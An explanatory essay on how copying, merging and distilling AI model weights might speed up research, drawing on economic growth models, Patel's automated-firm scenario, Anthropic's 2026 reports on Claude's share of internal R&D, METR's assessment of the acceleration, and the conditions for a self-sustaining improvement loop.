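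Research productivity is a better measure because it accounts for the number of researchers. If cheaper transmission gave only a one-time gain, research productivity should jump and then gradually fall back to its old path. If cheaper transmission raised φ, research productivity should stay above that path and fall by less each time the stock of ideas doubles. Atkeson and Burstein (2011), in *Aggregate Implications of Innovation Policy*, conclude that the response to extra research depends on two similar quantities, the initial rise in growth and the effect of past ideas on later research.

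The experience of the United States in the 1990s looks more like a one-time gain. Research productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, as networked computers spread, and then fell. By the 2000s it was lower than in the 1980s by a factor of 1.7. This is weak evidence, because it is a single episode and computers did much more than transmit knowledge.

Fields of research would provide many more cases. Researchers could record when each field got online journals or a shared database, then follow its results and its number of researchers for several decades. If cheaper transmission only adds to effective effort, fields with a low β should gain far more than fields with a high β. On the estimates above, doubling effective effort would eventually raise transistor density 32-fold but corn yields by only 10 to 17 percent. If fields with a high β gained just as much, extra effort could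 not be the only cause, and φ may have risen. The number of researchers also matters because a field that becomes more productive may attract money and people, and the added effort could make a one-time gain look permanent.

Experimenters could measure α and β′ in Henrich's model directly. They could teach a craft such as net-making to a group of beginners, have the best member of each group teach the next, and record the average loss (α) and the spread of results (β′). Running the experiment once with a live teacher and once with a film would show whether better transmission reduces only the loss or also the spread. In real trades, historians could count how many distinct ways of doing the same job survived after a printed manual appeared.

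## How much could copying AI weights speed things up?

Copying an AI system's weights passes on the skill itself, whereas paper, print, post and the telegraph carried words and figures. The best evidence of how much this speeds up research comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and uses thousands of copies of them to develop new ones. In November 2026 outside reviewers estimated, with a wide margin of error, that its models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. The estimate covers only AI development, which may be a poor guide to medicine or farming.

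### Copying, merging and distillation

To copy a trained model, engineers send the file of weights to another computer, load it into memory and run the same program, which does arithmetic with the weights. The second computer needs enough memory and suitable chips, but the copied model needs no further training.

People can't copy what they know the way computers can copy AI weights. Geoffrey Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains that digital computers keep the program separate from the machine, so a model survives when the machine breaks. Knowledge in a brain, or in a computer built to work like one, depends on the quirks of that particular hardware and is lost with it. A younger brain can only imitate what the older one does, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

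*Merging* combines what several copies have learned. Suppose engineers start 1,000 copies from the same weights and train each on different data. Training changes every weight a little. The engineers then average the changes and apply the result to all the copies:

new weight = old weight + average change.

If a weight starts at 0.50 and three copies change it by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04, the average change is +0.02 and the merged weight is 0.52. Every copy now benefits somewhat from data that only one of them saw. According to Hinton, this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

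Averaging works mainly between models that started from the same weights. For example, two tiny networks might each rate dough by its warmth and wetness, using two units (the small calculators that make up a network). In one network, the first unit responds only to warmth and the second only to wetness. In the other, the roles are reversed. Both networks work equally well, but averaging them makes each unit respond half to warmth and half to wetness, so the merged network can't distinguish a warm, dry dough from a cool, wet one. The units in copies with a common origin mostly keep the same roles, at least until the copies have trained apart for a long time.

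*Distillation* works even between models with no common origin. One model, the teacher, answers a large number of questions, and engineers train another, the student, to give the same answers. The student can be smaller or have a different design. Its owner needs only the teacher's answers, not the teacher's weights, so distillation is much closer than copying weights to how a master teaches an apprentice. But the training takes a lot of computing, and the student learns only what the questions bring out. A student trained on a million answers about chemistry may still be poor at law.

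### Eighty seconds or 6,500 years

A large model might have a trillion weights. At 8 bits each they take up 8 × 10^12 bits, and a fast data-centre link carries 100 gigabits (10^11 bits) a second, so sending the model takes

8 × 10^12 / 10^11 = 80 seconds.

Speech is far slower. Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that speakers convey about 39 bits a second on average, with fairly small differences between languages. Someone talking nonstop at that rate would need about 6,500 years to convey the same number of bits. On this measure, copying weights is about 2.6 billion times as fast as talking.

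Bits are a poor measure of knowledge, though. A file of a trillion random numbers would take the same 80 seconds to send and would contain no knowledge. Engineers can often store weights at 4 bits with little loss of ability, which halves the sending time. How much speech conveys also depends on what the listener already knows. "Close the main valve" takes about a second to say and can stop a flood, because a plumber's apprentice already knows from years of training what a main valve is.

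A more useful comparison is how long it takes before the recipient can do the job. If an engineer needs ten years of training and a computer needs ten minutes to receive and load a copy, the copy is ready about half a million times sooner. This advantage applies only to jobs the model can already do. Speed can also be a poor measure of a technology's benefits, as with the Atlantic telegraph, whose measured gain for trade was far smaller than its cut in delay.

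### A company staffed by copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes what companies might do with AI systems that can do almost anything a person can, though he gives only 25 percent odds that his picture is roughly right. A company could copy its best engineer a million times, with all the engineer's judgment and tacit knowledge, or copy a whole team that had worked well together and assign it to a thousand projects. It could also afford to give each model far more expertise than any person has, because it would pay for the training only once.

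A simple formula shows how much this saves:

cost per copy = training cost / number of copies + running cost.

Suppose training costs $1 billion and running one copy for a year costs $20,000. With 1,000 copies, each costs about $1 million in the first year, including its share of the training. With a million copies, each costs $21,000, nearly all of it for running. The remaining costs then determine the price, as they did for books after Gutenberg. Patel accepts this and says computing power, not talent, would then be the limit.

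Patel's second argument is that copies could pool their experience. A thousand copies that each handle 50 car repairs a day would see 50,000 in a day, as many as a mechanic who does five a day sees in 40 years. If engineers could merge what the copies learned, every copy would have a career's worth of experience by the next morning. But many of those repairs would involve the same few faults, so the merged model would learn far fewer than 50,000 different lessons. Patel also speculates that copies could share summaries or their internal representations directly, and that engineers could edit the weights to add particular insights.

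### No years of study

Human researchers spend many years learning before they can contribute anything new. In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. He found that, over time, inventors had become older when they got their first patent, more specialized, and more likely to work in teams. Patel likewise says that top achievers are getting older. An AI system that receives a copy of the weights doesn't need these years of learning.

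It is possible to put a bound on that particular saving. If a share *s* of a career goes on learning, the rest is left for research, and removing the learning multiplies research time by

1 / (1 − *s*).

With *s* at 0.3, the result is 1.43. Doubling research time would require an *s* of 0.5, and a tenfold gain would require 0.9, which would leave a researcher only four or five working years in a career. If ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate for the American economy, 1.43 times the effort would eventually leave the stock of ideas only about 13 percent higher than it would otherwise be.

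The true saving could be smaller, because doctoral students already do research while they learn. It could also be larger over time. If learning would otherwise have grown to take half a career, removing it would double research time. The bound also assumes a fixed number of researchers, which copying can increase. So the years of study saved are a minor part of Patel's case, which depends mostly on how many copies can do useful research and what else that research needs.

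### What copies don't make cheaper

A thousand copies of a plant breeder would still have to wait a season for the wheat to ripen. Doctors testing a drug have to see what happens to patients. AI researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and copying a researcher does not supply the computers needed to do this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI systems helping to develop better ones, cites an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs took only 10 percent.

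Cunningham and colleagues show how one slow step can limit the whole. Suppose a model needs two kinds of computation that add up, so that

1 / *A* = 1 / *A*₁ + 1 / *A*₂,

where *A* is the overall efficiency and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. If the two parts start out equal and AI systems make the second one free, overall efficiency doubles and then stops improving until somebody speeds up the first. Some parts also have a low ceiling. A program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. They expect this to produce growth spurts in AI progress, which end when the part that AI can improve stops mattering.

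Identical copies may also lack variety. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) points out that large models are most accurate in situations that were common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. Copies share these weaknesses, so when one misses a mistake, most of the others will probably miss it too. The experiments with groups of students also suggest that a lack of variety can do harm, since seeing everyone's answers kept groups from finding the best remedy.

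Engineers can create some variety by giving copies different data, tools or instructions. *When AI builds itself* describes a test of this kind, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic's researchers gave a group of Claude agents (copies that can run programs and act on the results) the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed and tested ideas and shared findings with each other. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

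If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, they closed 0.29 percentage points of the gap per hour, compared with 0.12 for the agents. The last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close, so this doesn't show that the agents were less skilled. But it suggests that the agents' advantage came largely from how many there were, since Anthropic could run them in parallel for about $22 an hour each. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

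### Copying was already part of the pace

Sceptics can also point out that copying weights is an old practice. Companies have run many copies of their models for years, and training a large model already involves combining the changes to its weights that thousands of chips compute from different data. The rate of AI progress up to 2025 therefore already includes much of the benefit Hinton describes, and on this view there is no reason to expect copying to cause a sudden jump.

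The reply is that the earlier copies could not do research. Roughly,

research effort = people + copies × (share of a researcher's work that one copy does).

If a model can do none of a researcher's work, a million copies add nothing. If it can do 1 percent, a million copies do as much as 10,000 researchers. Copying becomes valuable as the model becomes useful, even if the ability to copy stays the same. This argument is strong, but the 1 percent may be only the easy part, and 10,000 researchers who could do only that part would soon run out of work.

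The tasks that models can do have grown. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This task is unusually easy to check because the goal is fixed and a clock measures the result.

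Choosing what to do next is a harder test. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and had another Claude judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. Because the researcher had chosen badly in every case, a score above half doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than a researcher. With 129 cases, the 13-point rise is only just larger than chance could explain. It is weak evidence that the gap in judgment is closing, and Anthropic says that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

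### Is it another kind of print?

Farrell, Gopnik and their co-authors class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies as *cultural and social technologies*, which let people use what others have learned. They think it is a mistake to treat the models as minds that might one day become researchers. A market price sums up the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers and loses most of the detail. In the same way, a large model sums up an enormous amount of human writing, which people can then search, rearrange and translate into other forms. Cosma Shalizi (2025), a co-author, writes that a cultural technology changes transmission itself, as printing did, and that large language models are a new form of information retrieval.

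If they are right, copying weights is like cheaply copying a very good library. It should help diffusion a great deal, but discovery would still depend on people who can form new ideas and check them against the world. These researchers think print and markets helped transform society in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and say it is too early to know whether large models will do as much. They also suggest that groups of models with different perspectives could debate each other to make up for the lack of variety.

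The part of their argument that has held up worst is the March 2025 claim that AI systems that act on the world and revise their ideas were still "very far" from human abilities. By the following spring, Claude agents were designing and running their own experiments on a problem people had set. Farrell and Shalizi still call the comparison with agents a category error in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They can fairly say that Claude learned from human writing and ratings, and that people chose the problem. But a research assistant also learns from others and works on someone else's problem, and we would still count the assistant's findings as new. The pace of discovery depends less on what kind of technology AI is than on whether people using it find things they would not otherwise have found, and how soon.

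### Anthropic's figures for 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude did at least large portions of the task under close direction, but it did none of the work fully independently. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

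If the 26 percent of the work took no time and everything else took as long as before, the company would work 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller because people have to check what it does. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Its engineers were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

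METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, then spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's records, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The table shows how much this estimate depends on its inputs.

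| Estimated speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
| About 1.7 times | Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 times (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's benchmark index, including unreleased models |
| 1.4 times | METR's estimate when it includes other companies' models |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | METR's estimates under different ways of analysing the benchmarks |

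METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Applied to the figure of 1.9, that would mean a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, but Lorica does not name them.

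The benchmarks test tasks with clear answers, so they may exaggerate the real improvement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate since. A year of data is too little to distinguish a one-time jump (a level effect) from a lasting increase in the rate of progress (a growth effect).

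Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, and said that publishing the details would help other companies go faster. METR's independence makes its estimate better evidence than Anthropic's own, but readers still have to trust its judgment of data they cannot see.

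Employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. They need not contradict its own figure, though. If staff really did half of the necessary work 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed, the whole would go

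1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) ≈ 1.85 times as fast.

The other half could be waiting for experiments to finish, deciding what to try, or reading what the agents produced. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further gains in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and said it was not confident.

### Whether the loop feeds itself

A company that uses better models to make better models has a feedback loop, and the loop could in principle speed up without any further help. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong it would have to be. Better algorithms give a more capable model for the same amount of computing, and a more capable model helps researchers find better algorithms. They call progress self-sustaining if it would keep accelerating even with no growth in staff or computing. This requires

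return to research × effort gained per point of ability × points gained from better algorithms > 1.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They put it at about 1, because both appear to have roughly tripled every year. In the previous section's terms, β is about 1 for AI algorithms, compared with about 3 for the American economy, so extra effort yields much more progress here. They estimate the last term at 6.5 points each time efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point of ability adds at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15 percent, to research effort.

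To estimate the actual figure, they took Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9 percent a point. They think even this is too high, because the fourfold estimate is very likely an exaggeration. So the loop was probably not sustaining itself in that period, although they add that its strength has been increasing.

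A loop below the threshold could still matter a great deal. With a return to research of 1, the formula implies that feedback multiplies the long-run growth that comes from more staff and computing by

1 / (1 − 0.087 × 6.5) ≈ 2.3.

If productivity doubles instead of quadrupling, the multiplier is about 1.4. METR's estimate of a doubling is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade if the company stopped adding people and chips. The multiplier also takes time to build up, so under the model, Anthropic may not have seen all of it yet.

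More recent self-reports would put the loop closer to the threshold. Anthropic's staff reported twice as large a gain from the newest model as from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, that doubling would meet the 15 percent condition if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. But these were informal polls, and labour is only one input to research, so doubling the speed of staff would not double the whole research effort.

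Even a self-sustaining loop might speed up only some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems' abilities are more likely to accelerate first in work that a computer can check, such as mathematics, programming and algorithm design. Improving broader abilities may depend on real-world data that testing inside a computer can't supply. The economy could then grow at nearly its old rate while AI test scores rose faster every month. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that computing might grow faster than the economy can pay for, and that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

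### Applying the three historical views

The view that cheaper transmission speeds up discovery fits the copying of AI weights better than it fits printing in one respect. In Weitzman's model, progress is limited by how many promising ideas people can test. Cheap books do little to raise that number, but copies of a model that can run experiments raise it wherever tests are quick. To support this view, AI-assisted teams in fields besides AI would have to produce more results that independent experts judge important, for the same spending on computing and staff. If benchmark scores rose twice as fast while the number of such results grew at the same rate as before, that would count strongly against it.

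Sceptics who think transmission mostly follows progress can point to investment in AI. The total number of AI chips has been multiplying by about 3.3 each year, and staff numbers at the leading AI companies by two to three. Companies bought those chips and hired those people because they already expected AI to be profitable, much as printers went where the readers were. Every company can copy its own weights, so copying can't explain why some improve faster than others. METR's finding about training compute only partly weakens this argument, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. The sceptics' case would be stronger if progress at each company followed its total research spending, however much it used AI agents. It would be a natural experiment if an AI company had to switch off its research agents for a few weeks for a reason unrelated to its research. If its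 progress hardly slowed, the agents were contributing little.

The evidence so far best fits the view that transmission helps only where people can use what they receive. The clearest gains are in tasks with a fixed goal and a quick test, at a company full of experts who can choose problems and recognize a good result. Copying weights removes the need to learn beside an expert, but computing power, judgment about what to try, and direct experience of the problem remain scarce. On this view, companies with skilled staff and fast tests should gain much more from the same model than others. If a small workshop with no experts gained as much, the view would be wrong, at least for this technology.

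Some developers publish their models' weights, which gives researchers a way to compare the three views. Everyone can download the same file on the same day, but people differ in their skills and in how much computing they can afford. Researchers could pick groups whose results had been improving at similar rates before a release, some with good computers and experienced staff and others without, and follow them for several years afterward. They would need to adjust for groups that already had an equally good model through a paid service, since the release would change little for them.

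Measuring a speed-up inside AI companies depends on what they choose to reveal. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking several measures, including the share of AI research spending that goes to capital rather than people. A rising share would suggest that AI copies were taking over researchers' work, though it could also mean that chips had become more expensive.

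Cunningham and colleagues suggest trials in which a company would randomly give some teams extra computing and others extra staff, and compare their progress. The staff could be AI agents, which would make the trial cheaper and measure what another copy adds. If extra agents helped only the teams that also got extra computing, running experiments would be the bottleneck, and cheaper copies would not speed up progress much until chips became cheaper too.
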